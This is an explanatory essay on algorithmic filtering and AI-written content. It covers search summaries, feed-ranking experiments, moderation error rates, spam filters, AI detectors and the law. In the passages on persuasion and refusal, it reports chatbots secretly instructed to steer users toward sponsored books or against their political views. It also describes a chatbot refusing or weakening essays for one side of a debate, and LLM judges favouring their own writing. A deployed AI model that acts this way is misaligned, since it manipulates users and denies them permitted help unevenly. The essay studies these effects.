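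To produce an answer, the software chooses pages, selects claims from them and writes its own sentences. It can go wrong as a filter, by relying on a poor source, or as an author, by misreporting a good one. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) therefore treats the quality of the sources and the faithfulness of the claims to them as separate questions.

An AI answer also filters the pages below it, because some people read no further. In the Reuters Institute survey, 28% of people who had seen AI answers said they rarely or never clicked through to the sources, and 33% said they always or often did. Half of the people who had seen AI answers said they trusted them, though many reported checking elsewhere on health or politics.

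In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary. Others had one, at the top or in the middle, that stressed either benefits or harms. People's attitudes moved towards the side the summary took. Summaries that stressed harms also changed people's intentions and their support for policies, but the effects of those that stressed benefits were too small to distinguish from chance on both measures.

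Moving a harm summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with an effect of 0.27 for having a harm summary at all. The wording was the same in both positions, so a sizeable part of the influence came from ranking alone. For benefit summaries, the extra effect of the top position could be chance. The summaries also had more effect on people who knew little about the topic or trusted AI.

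In another experiment, *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) gave people an AI search tool's answers about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference. The answers contained information biased for or against the system, in either a neutral or a flattering tone. The choice of information strongly affected attitudes, and the flattering tone had a smaller effect. People who had already heard of ranked-choice voting were less affected by either. At least on a little-known policy, then, an AI tool's choice of facts seems to matter more than its tone, and choosing facts is closer to a gatekeeper's work than to an author's.

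Summaries of a single document raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A program that copies five sentences out of 100 is a filter, and choosing them takes about 26 bits. It can still mislead, for example by copying a claim and leaving out the sentence that qualifies it, but the original author wrote every sentence it shows. A program that writes a new paragraph of 500 letters makes far more choices and can state something that appears nowhere in the document. Wikipedia's editors objected to AI-generated summaries partly for this reason. The difference is a matter of degree, since a program could also copy phrases and join them with its own words. Courts need a clearer distinction when they decide whether ranking counts as speech.

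Chatbots that refuse requests are a less obvious case, because they have no finished item to block. By refusing, they still decide which texts people can produce with their help. Suppose 50 people ask a chatbot for an essay supporting a new law and 50 ask for one opposing it, and it writes 90% of the first group's essays and 30% of the second group's. It produces 45 essays for the law and 15 against, so 75% support the law, the same share as in the kettle review example. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that AI companies could tilt public debates this way by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

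A chatbot's refusal is more open than most filtering, because the person who asked knows about it and can write the essay unaided or ask another chatbot. The people who later read the essays don't know about the missing ones. A chatbot can also comply but write a weaker essay for one side, and even the person who asked may not notice.

### Experiments that reorder the feed

To measure how much a feed's ranking changes opinions, researchers have to alter the feeds of real users. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this without the platform's help in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025). They recruited 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign and had them install a browser extension. An LLM scored each political post for eight kinds of content, such as hostility towards the other party or support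 for political violence, and marked posts that had at least four. For a week, the extension moved the marked posts down for some users and added more of them for others.

People who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to about three years of change in hostility between the American parties. Only about a quarter of participants noticed an effect on their experience of X, and some of those guessed at changes the researchers had not made. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University, "We didn't remove anything," explaining that removal might have raised concerns about censorship. Reordering posts was enough to change people's feelings, although the study lasted only ten days and did not test whether the change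 persisted.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Over seven weeks in the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Users who had to switch to the algorithmic feed reacted differently from those who had to switch to the chronological one.

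Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised the share who called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable from 19.6% to 25.2%. It also made them more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime, and less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. It did not change which party they supported or how they felt about the other party. Among people who had been using the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one changed none of these views.

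The algorithm showed posts from news organisations 58% less often than the chronological feed did and posts from political activists 27% more often. It also somewhat favoured conservative posts. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds as well. This suggests that the filter had changed the users' own choices, so turning it off could not undo its influence. That may explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no political effect from replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one.

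The explanation is not certain, because the 24% of people who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed from the others in ways that nobody measured. The effects also came mainly from Republicans and independents, and X can change its algorithm at any time.

In the longest of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tried to make feeds less divisive. They assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 election. One alternative promoted posts showing qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and a second did the same and also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties, a fourth replaced them with posts that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, and a fifth added news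 from credible outlets. So some of these feeds added items as well as reordering them.

On average, the five new feeds narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. They had no effect on how much people knew about the news, on their well-being or on their support for political violence. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if platforms adopted such rankings for everyone, partly because people would adapt their posts to them. Over time, a ranking can thus influence what people write as well as what they see. The experiment could not measure this because the participants' feeds were a tiny part of each network and the extension worked only on desktop computers.

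### Search rankings and sales talk

Search rankings have produced some much larger effects in the laboratory. In five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India, biased rankings shifted voting preferences by 20% or more. Researchers call this the search engine manipulation effect. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) applied the method to topics other than elections, with 1,137 Americans who had no strong opinions on them.

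A separate preregistered experiment on five debated topics had less alarming findings. It gave everyone a balanced set of results and varied only how far the order favoured one side. Attitudes changed by similar amounts regardless of order. One possible reason for the difference is that order matters mainly to people who stop reading near the top. Someone who reads every result sees the same items in any order, so the ranking has not really filtered anything.

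Most experiments test either a ranking or a piece of AI writing, so their results are hard to compare. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested both on the same task. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep from a real catalogue, after secretly marking a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used a search engine that ranked the sponsored books near the top. Others talked to a chatbot that listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, or to one instructed to persuade people to choose them.

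| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, ranked near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, active persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot, persuasion with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot, persuasion with instructions to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

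The search ranking had almost no effect, since someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. The chatbot that only listed the sponsored books first had little more effect. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the share of people picking a sponsored book by another 34 percentage points, and the labels and warnings did not reliably reduce this effect. The accuracy figures are low mainly because few people reported any steering. Those who noticed the persuading chatbot's bias usually identified the right books.

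In this case, writing had a much stronger effect than ranking. But a random book is hard to promote by position alone, since readers know what they like, and a search engine that ranked books by its guess at each reader's taste might do better. The persuading chatbot also both ranked and wrote, putting the sponsored books first and then arguing for them. People who had used it were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After the researchers revealed the promotion, about 5% of participants in each persuasion group changed their minds.

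### AI that argues

The experiments on political persuasion let the AI write anything. In their main studies, Hackenburg and colleagues had people in Britain rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rate it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI moved opinions by 13.9 points on average, and elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3. In a comparison with professional fundraisers for Save the Children, the AI raised donations by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, and the fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

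The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to replies of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell when a persuader was making things up. An AI could also give a one-sided picture using only true claims, as the kettle reviews did, by leaving out the facts on the other side.

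When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

People in these studies had agreed to talk about politics, which they seldom do with a chatbot unprompted. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) therefore built a chatbot for everyday use and had 3,160 American voters use it for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic could come up naturally. Others used an ordinary version and had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

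If the participants' answers had been votes on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have moved 21% of the votes and the eight weeks of covert argument about 1%, which could be chance. The covert version had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It mentioned the topic in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to encourage it. Its arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who received more of them were no more persuaded than people who received fewer.

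Users of the covert version were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues point out that a company wanting a larger effect would have to argue more often or more forcefully, which would be easier to notice. They add that their chatbot had restrained instructions and no special training in persuasion, so a determined company might achieve more.

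### Comparing the effects

Several of these experiments report their results in standard deviations, which allows a rough comparison:

| What people encountered | How long | Change in attitudes (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds designed to be less divisive (Stray and colleagues) | Up to six months | 0.03 |
| A chatbot that argued covertly (Velez and colleagues) | Eight weeks | 0.03 |
| X's algorithm in place of a chronological feed (Gauthier and colleagues) | Seven weeks | 0.12 |
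| An AI summary on a search page (Xu and colleagues) | One page | 0.25 to 0.27 |
| A chatbot that argued openly (Velez and colleagues) | One conversation | 0.36 |

The three smallest effects come from field experiments that followed people in their everyday lives for weeks. The two largest come from single exposures that the researchers arranged and measured immediately afterwards. So effect size depends at least as much on the kind of experiment as on whether the AI filtered or wrote. In the field experiments, filtering by X's ranking had a larger effect than writing by the covert chatbot, but with the books, writing had the larger effect.

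We can't draw a firmer conclusion from these numbers because the experiments measured different things. Feelings towards a rival party are probably harder to change than a view on basic income, which few people have thought much about. A standard deviation is also a different amount of change on each scale. The 0.12 for X applies only to people who had been avoiding the algorithm, and the measured effect on everyone else was close to zero. The chatbots were meant to persuade, whereas X's algorithm mostly promoted whatever people engaged with. A feed that its owner designed to persuade might have a larger effect. Nobody has run a field experiment in which a filter and an AI author try to change the same opinion in similar people for the same length of time.

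These figures also don't account for reach. A feed chooses what people see every time they open the app, while a chatbot usually discusses a subject only after the user raises it. About 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned elections or voting in one week of September 2026, according to company figures that Velez and colleagues cite. If one user in 20 had an openly persuasive conversation with an effect of 21 points, the average shift across all users would be about one point, no more than the covert chatbot seems to have achieved.

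## What automated filters wrongly remove, and how it can be measured

The experiments on feeds and search results tested filters that worked as intended, but filters also make mistakes. When a filter targets something rare, most of what it removes can be acceptable, even if it wrongly removes only a small share of acceptable posts.

Suppose people publish 10 million posts on a platform and 1% of them, or 100,000, break its rules. The filter catches 90% of these and wrongly removes 1% of the rest. It takes down 90,000 bad posts. But 1% of the 9.9 million good posts is 99,000, so 52% of its removals are errors. The cause is the base rate, because good posts outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1. The same filter does much better where violations are common and much worse where they are rare:

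| Posts that break the rules | Bad posts removed | Good posts removed | Share of removals that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900,000 | 90,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 90,000 | 99,000 | 52% |
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 99,900 | 92% |

If 1% of posts are bad, the filter could wrongly remove only about one good post in 1,000 for errors to fall to a tenth of removals.

Engineers measure such a filter by its precision, the share of removals that are correct (48% in the example); its recall, the share of violations it finds (90%); and its accuracy, the share of all its decisions that are correct (98.9%). Accuracy is the least useful, since a filter that removed nothing would score 99%. For this reason, *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) argues that platforms should give precision and recall when European law requires them to report how accurate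 their filters are.

### Sampling what the filter removed and what it kept

The platform in the example can estimate its precision by having people check a small random sample of 1,000 removed posts against the rules. They will find about 524 acceptable, with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

Recall is much harder to measure, because the missed violations are scattered among the posts that stayed up. The filter left 9,811,000 posts online, and 10,000 of them break the rules, about one in 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 kept posts would contain about one missed violation. The sample would have a 36% chance of containing none, which would suggest that the filter missed nothing, while a sample with two would put the number of missed violations at about twice the true figure. To estimate that number to within about 20%, reviewers would have to read nearly 100,000 posts to find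 around 100 violations.

Wei and colleagues found in simulations that stratified sampling reduces the amount of reviewing needed. A second classifier sorts the kept posts by how suspicious they look, and reviewers read more of the suspicious ones. If it picks out 100,000 suspicious posts containing 8,000 of the 10,000 missed violations, reviewers would find about 80 violations in a sample of 1,000, which is enough to estimate that the group contains between roughly 6,300 and 9,700. They would still know little about the 2,000 violations in the other 9.7 million posts, so the method depends on how good the second classifier is.

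Sampling also relies on the people who label the posts. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company may have two people judge a sampled post, with a third to break ties. This catches individual mistakes, but not a misunderstanding of the rules that all three share. These statistics count a removal as wrong only if the post didn't break the platform's own policy, so someone who thinks the policy is too strict will count many more.

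### Why appeals give a biased estimate

Appeals already give platforms another source of information about mistakes, but the people who appeal are not a random sample of those whose posts were removed. Suppose that in the example, 10% of people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, compared with 2% of people whose posts broke the rules. The platform receives 9,900 justified appeals and 1,800 unjustified ones. If it judges them all correctly, it reverses 85% of the removals that people appealed and 5% of all removals. Neither figure is close to the true error rate of 52%.

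The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users in the EU appealed through the platforms' own complaint systems. In the first half of 2025, users also took about 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok to independent settlement bodies, which overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Both percentages cover only decisions that users contested, so neither is an error rate for moderation as a whole, and the second comes from users determined enough to pursue a complaint outside the platform.

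Reversals can still prove that a platform made at least a certain number of mistakes. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out that each successful appeal is a removal the platform itself admits was wrong. This minimum holds no matter who appealed or why, because mistakes that nobody appealed can only add to the total. In their example, a platform with a target of at most 3% errors makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 of them. At least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, so the platform missed its target unless it can show that more than 36% of the reversals were not real corrections.

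Reversals on appeal can show how many removals were wrong only if they come from the group of removals being measured and the second reviewer applies the same rules to the same evidence. If a platform restores posts whenever it is in doubt, the number of reversals is no longer a count of mistakes. A low number doesn't prove that few removals were wrong, since a platform can lower it by rejecting more appeals.

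TikTok's published numbers illustrate how the method might work. For the second half of 2025, TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated removals in the EU were correct, which leaves 2.4% wrong. In the last quarter of that year, according to businesscafe.lk's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, it removed 175.3 million videos worldwide and reinstated 8.4 million, or 4.8%. Both figures may be right, because they cover different regions and periods, and the reinstated videos may include some that were removed by people rather than software, or before that quarter. But a regulator who had both numbers for the same set of videos could tell whether the 2.4% was believable.

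### The error rates that platforms publish

Meta has gradually published more about its mistakes. It admitted that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been errors, not counting its action against large spam attacks, and followed this up in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). It then narrowed what its automated systems look for. By August 2025, Meta said in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had cut mistakes in the United States by more than 75%.

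Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave worldwide precision figures for the first time, more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted, and that about one removal in ten was wrong. These figures describe the same mistakes, first as a share of all posts and then as a share of removals. The absolute number is perhaps clearer. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, gives Meta's count as over 36.5 million wrongly removed items on Facebook and over 16.2 million on Instagram in that quarter, or more than 570,000 a day.

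By mid-2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Short failures may not show up in the average. At the end of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls "a very brief period".

Social Media Today objects that Meta reduced mistakes partly by letting through posts that its systems could detect, the same trade-off as in setting a spam filter's threshold. Meta replies that the prevalence of harmful posts (their share of what people see) has stayed about the same for most kinds of harm. But that estimate depends on how reviewers label samples, and Meta attributed a rise in its 2025 estimates for nudity and bullying largely to better training for those reviewers. In March 2026 it announced that AI would help to measure prevalence too.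 Agarwal and colleagues warn that if the filter and the people or programs that check it misread the rules in the same way, the published error rate will be too low.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) obliges platforms to publish indicators of their automated filters' accuracy. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected those for the second half of 2025, the first that platforms had to submit on a common template. Five of the eight platforms reported these overall figures:

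| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86% | 0.15% |

Facebook's filter has 100% accuracy, to the nearest percent, but misses nearly half of the violations. If the three figures in YouTube's row describe the same set of posts, about 1.1% of them broke the rules, and the filter found fewer than two in every 1,000 of the posts that did. That seems implausibly low, especially as YouTube reported near-perfect recall for advertisements, so the company probably counted something different from the others.

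Instagram's 97% also seems inconsistent with the 87% Meta gave for Instagram worldwide in an overlapping period. The European figure covers only automated decisions, so human reviewers or non-European posts may explain the lower worldwide figure, but outsiders cannot check. Agarwal and colleagues add that the law doesn't define "accuracy". A platform may define it as the share of decisions not overturned on appeal, and then raise its score by granting fewer appeals.

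### Meta's AI moderators

Meta's move from human review to large language models makes these measurements more important. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that LLMs have already replaced about half of the company's requests for human review. TikTok is further along, having removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Drecksler's *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026).

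Meta says that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. If human reviewers correctly removed 90 posts for every 10 they removed wrongly, and "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the AI would correctly remove 99 and wrongly remove 8.7. The share of errors would fall from 10% to about 8%. This improvement is modest, and the total number of wrongful removals could still rise. As Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) acknowledges, more enforcement at the same precision means more wrongful removals. An AI that is slightly more accurate than people but handles twice as many posts will make more mistakes than they did.

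Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports larger gains on particular tasks. It describes a system that caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta compares each system with its most experienced reviewers before using it, and says the new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, while the older ones covered about 80 languages.

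Some Meta employees gave the Guardian a very different account in November 2026. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises their complaints that the AI misses nuance, particularly outside English, and takes down posts it should leave up, and that people who lose a post find it harder than before to reach anyone who can help. The Guardian, as quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026), reported that layoffs had left "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Meta denied any political bias and said that people can appeal.

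The staff and the company could both be right, because the average can improve while results get much worse for some users. For example, human reviewers might make 1,000 mistakes, 950 in widely used languages and 50 in the others. If the AI cuts the 950 to 760 but raises the 50 to 110, the total falls 13% to 870, even though mistakes in the less widely used languages more than double. Meta could settle the question by publishing its test results for each language.

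There is little evidence from outside the platforms. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) cites a monitoring group, Repro Uncensored, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. Like appeals, these counts include only cases that somebody noticed and reported, so part of the rise may reflect the group becoming better known. Meta's training method may matter more. Its models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals, as heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* explains, so where those reviewers misread a dialect, the models probably will too.

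### Arabic, dialects and evidence of war crimes

The same groups, including Palestinian and LGBTQ+ advocates, have complained about wrongful removal for years, according to the EFF. Arabic is the best-documented case. In 2021, Politico reported on an internal Facebook document leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. According to the document, algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. If that means 77% of the deleted posts were harmless, a filter needn't be especially bad to produce that figure. The filter in the example above would reach it if one post in 300 broke the rule, and posts that support terrorism are surely rarer than that.

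During the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, Meta removed too much Arabic content and, relative to Arabic, too little Hebrew content, according to a 2022 report it commissioned from the consultancy BSR. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it sometimes sent Arabic posts to reviewers who did not know the dialect. A contractor trying to block the name of an armed group mistakenly put the hashtag #AlAqsa on a blocklist, which hid posts about one of the holiest mosques in Islam.

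In March 2024 the Oversight Board advised Meta to end its blanket ban on using "shaheed" to refer to people Meta lists as dangerous. The word often means "martyr" but has several other senses, and the Board said it accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on Meta's platforms. European reporting rules would not expose such errors, because the DSA requires accuracy figures for the EU's 24 official languages, which do not include Arabic. Only four of the eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied gave figures by language.

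The same problem occurs between dialects of one language. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), by Maarten Sap and colleagues, found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators had marked harmless expressions in the dialect as rude in the training data, and the classifiers learned to do the same. Annotators were much less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect it was probably in. An LLM that applies a written policy doesn't learn directly from such labels, but it has learned from text that contains the same prejudice.

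The most serious losses may be videos of atrocities. In August 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, based on videos of killings that had circulated on social media. That same month, Syrian groups documenting their country's war found that YouTube's new software for detecting extremism was removing their footage. A clip of an execution looks much the same whether the killers posted it to boast or a witness posted it to accuse them, so a filter that judges only the images cannot tell the two apart. In *"Video Unavailable"* (2020), Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 social media items it had cited in its reports since 2007 and found that 619, or 11%, were gone. It could not say how many of them software had removed.

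Appeals are little help here because the uploader may be dead, in prison or without an account, and investigators cannot appeal the removal of a video they never saw. If a filter removes the footage before anyone views it, nobody else has a chance to save a copy.

### Political mail and Gmail's spam filter

Even spam filters, the most widely accepted automated filters, have caused a long political dispute. Before the 2020 American election, Hassan Iqbal and colleagues at North Carolina State University subscribed 102 new email accounts to candidates' mailing lists. *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022) reports where more than 300,000 messages ended up. Gmail sent 67.6% of right-wing candidates' mail to spam, compared with 8.2% of left-wing candidates' mail. Outlook and Yahoo sent a larger share of left-wing mail to spam, but the gap was smaller.

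Republicans took this as proof of censorship. The Republican National Committee sued Google in October 2022. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2023 and dismissed the committee's amended complaint in 2024. In August 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to Google's parent company that partisan filtering might break consumer protection law. Google answered that its filter treats all senders alike and relies on signals such as how often users mark a sender's mail as spam.

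The study measured how much mail Gmail filtered, not how much it filtered wrongly. Suppose recipients of one party's mail report 60% of it as spam and recipients of the other's report 10%. A filter that follows these reports would treat the parties very differently but make few mistakes by its users' standard. It would also filter more of a party's mail if the party sent more messages or bought lists of people who never signed up. But if opponents subscribe to a party's list to report its messages, the same filter would block mail that supporters want. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to ask recipients which messages they wanted, which the study could not do because its test accounts had no real users.

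The study found that Gmail's filter responded more than the others when an account moved messages out of the spam folder. Users can thus correct the filter, but only if they check the folder. In 2022 Google piloted the opposite arrangement, in which approved campaigns bypassed the spam filter until a recipient objected. It ended the pilot in early 2023.

### AI detectors as filters against AI authors

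AI detectors are also filters, but they classify text by whether a person or an AI wrote it, instead of by what kind of message it is. The first ones performed poorly. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that caught 26% of AI-written text and flagged 9% of human writing as AI-written, and withdrew it within six months.

AI detectors also made more mistakes with some groups of writers than with others. Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam, and on essays by American eighth-graders. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) reports that the detectors classified the American essays almost perfectly but called 61% of the exam essays AI-written, on average. All seven wrongly flagged the same 18 exam essays. The detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller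 vocabulary write more predictably. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the exam essays, the false positive rate fell to about 12%.

Newer commercial detectors are much better. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested several in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). The best, Pangram, almost never mislabeled human or AI text in medium and long passages, while an older open-source detector flagged a large share of human text as AI. Some detectors missed far more AI text after another program had reworded it to seem human. Such results go out of date because models and rewording tools change quickly. A detector that does well on reviews and news stories may also do worse on the writing of a particular group.

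Even a detector with a low error rate can wrongly flag many papers. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in 2023 after calculating that, at the company's claimed false positive rate of 1%, it would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 student papers the university submitted the year before. How far a teacher should trust a flag also depends on how many students use AI. If a detector with the same false positive rate catches 90% of AI-written papers, and 10% of all papers are AI-written, 9% of the flagged papers are wrongly flagged. If only 1% are AI-written, 52% of the flags are wrong, as with the posts. Since AI use has become common, a flag is better evidence than it was in 2023, except in classes or communities where hardly anyone uses AI.

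Because a wrong accusation is hard to disprove, Wikipedia's editors do not decide a case on a detector's score alone. Where institutions are less careful, even writers the detector never flags have a reason to change how they write, for example by avoiding the phrases and punctuation that readers associate with chatbots.

### LLM judges that prefer LLM writing

While detectors act against AI text, LLMs used as judges may favour it. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues gave models pairs of products, scientific papers or films, with one item described by a person and the other by an LLM, and asked them to choose one. The models chose the item with the LLM-written description more often than people did. If this were only because the LLMs wrote better descriptions, people should have preferred them about as strongly.

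Part of the cause may be that models recognise their own style. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that the better a model could tell its own summaries from others, the more it preferred its own. Training models to recognise their own text better also strengthened this preference.

The preference is not universal. The models that Haverals and Martin tested showed none when the texts had no labels, perhaps because Queneau's writing is harder to improve on than a product description, and they marked down whatever was labelled as AI writing. Together, these results give people whose work a model will judge a reason to hide their use of AI, since admitting it may lose them marks and using it silently may gain them some. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), by Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi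 Jiang, simulated hiring for 24 occupations and found that applicants who wrote their résumé with the same model that the employer used for screening were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own.

### Filters on what AI learns from

Some filters select text for AI models rather than human readers. Developers collect billions of web pages to train LLMs, then discard most of them using software that screens for spam, obscenity and bad writing. This filtering shapes what an LLM writes, since the model cannot learn from the discarded pages.

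C4, a widely used collection of web text, left out every page that contained any word on a blocklist of several hundred, most of them sexual. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) reports that the blocklist removed 42% of the text in African American English and 32% of the text in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of the text in White-aligned English. It also removed many harmless pages that mentioned gay and lesbian people. A model trained on less text in a dialect is likely to understand that dialect less well, so if a platform uses the model to moderate posts, it may also wrongly remove posts by the people whose writing the blocklist excluded.

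Later developers replaced word lists with classifiers that estimate quality. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues applied a filter like the one used for GPT-3 to articles from American high school newspapers. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) reports that the filter favoured articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas.

LLMs now do some of this judging. To build the data set FineWeb-Edu in 2024, the company Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 score about 460,000 web pages for educational value, trained a small classifier to imitate the scores, and used it to discard 92% of a very large collection. If LLM judges prefer LLM writing, such a filter may admit more and more machine text as the web fills with it. Developers have reason to avoid this. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when models are repeatedly trained on the output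 of earlier models, rare kinds of text disappear first and the later models eventually produce nonsense, though mixing in human text slows the decline.

Developers can run an AI detector over training pages to keep out machine text. A detector that wrongly flags one human page in 1,000 would discard a million of every billion human pages. That loss is small if the mistakes are random, but if they fall mostly on people writing in a second language, as they did in Liang's test, the next model will learn less from those people.

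## How the law treats those who select and those who write

When a false article damages someone's reputation, that person can usually sue its author. Whether they can also sue the company whose software showed readers the article depends on the country. In the United States they usually cannot, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 treats an online service very differently when it selects content than when it creates it. The European Union relies more on duties to inform people, and it places some on those who select content and some on those who create it.

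### What Section 230 protects

Congress passed Section 230 because two court rulings had together made it legally safer for online services to delete nothing than to filter what their users posted. In 1991 a federal court found that CompuServe, an online service that did not check what appeared in its forums, was not liable for defamation in a newsletter there. In 1995 a New York court held that its rival Prodigy was liable as a publisher for its users' posts, partly because it deleted offensive ones.

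The statute's first main rule, quoted in the magazine Reason, is that no online service counts as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The second protects a service that, in good faith, removes material it considers objectionable. The author of a post remains liable for it.

The first rule does not cover content that the service itself provides, and the statute defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information. One post can therefore have two providers. In 2008, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on Roommates.com, a site that required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, then matched them on the answers. The court held that the site had helped to develop the resulting discriminatory listings, but that it kept its immunity for whatever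 users wrote in an open comments box.

Suppose a review on a review site falsely says that a restaurant's food poisoned a customer. Section 230 protects the site if it leaves the review up, and most courts would also protect it if its software ranked the review first. If an employee adds a false sentence saying that inspectors closed the restaurant, the site is the author of that sentence and the restaurant can sue. The law is much less clear if AI writes "customers report food poisoning" above the reviews.

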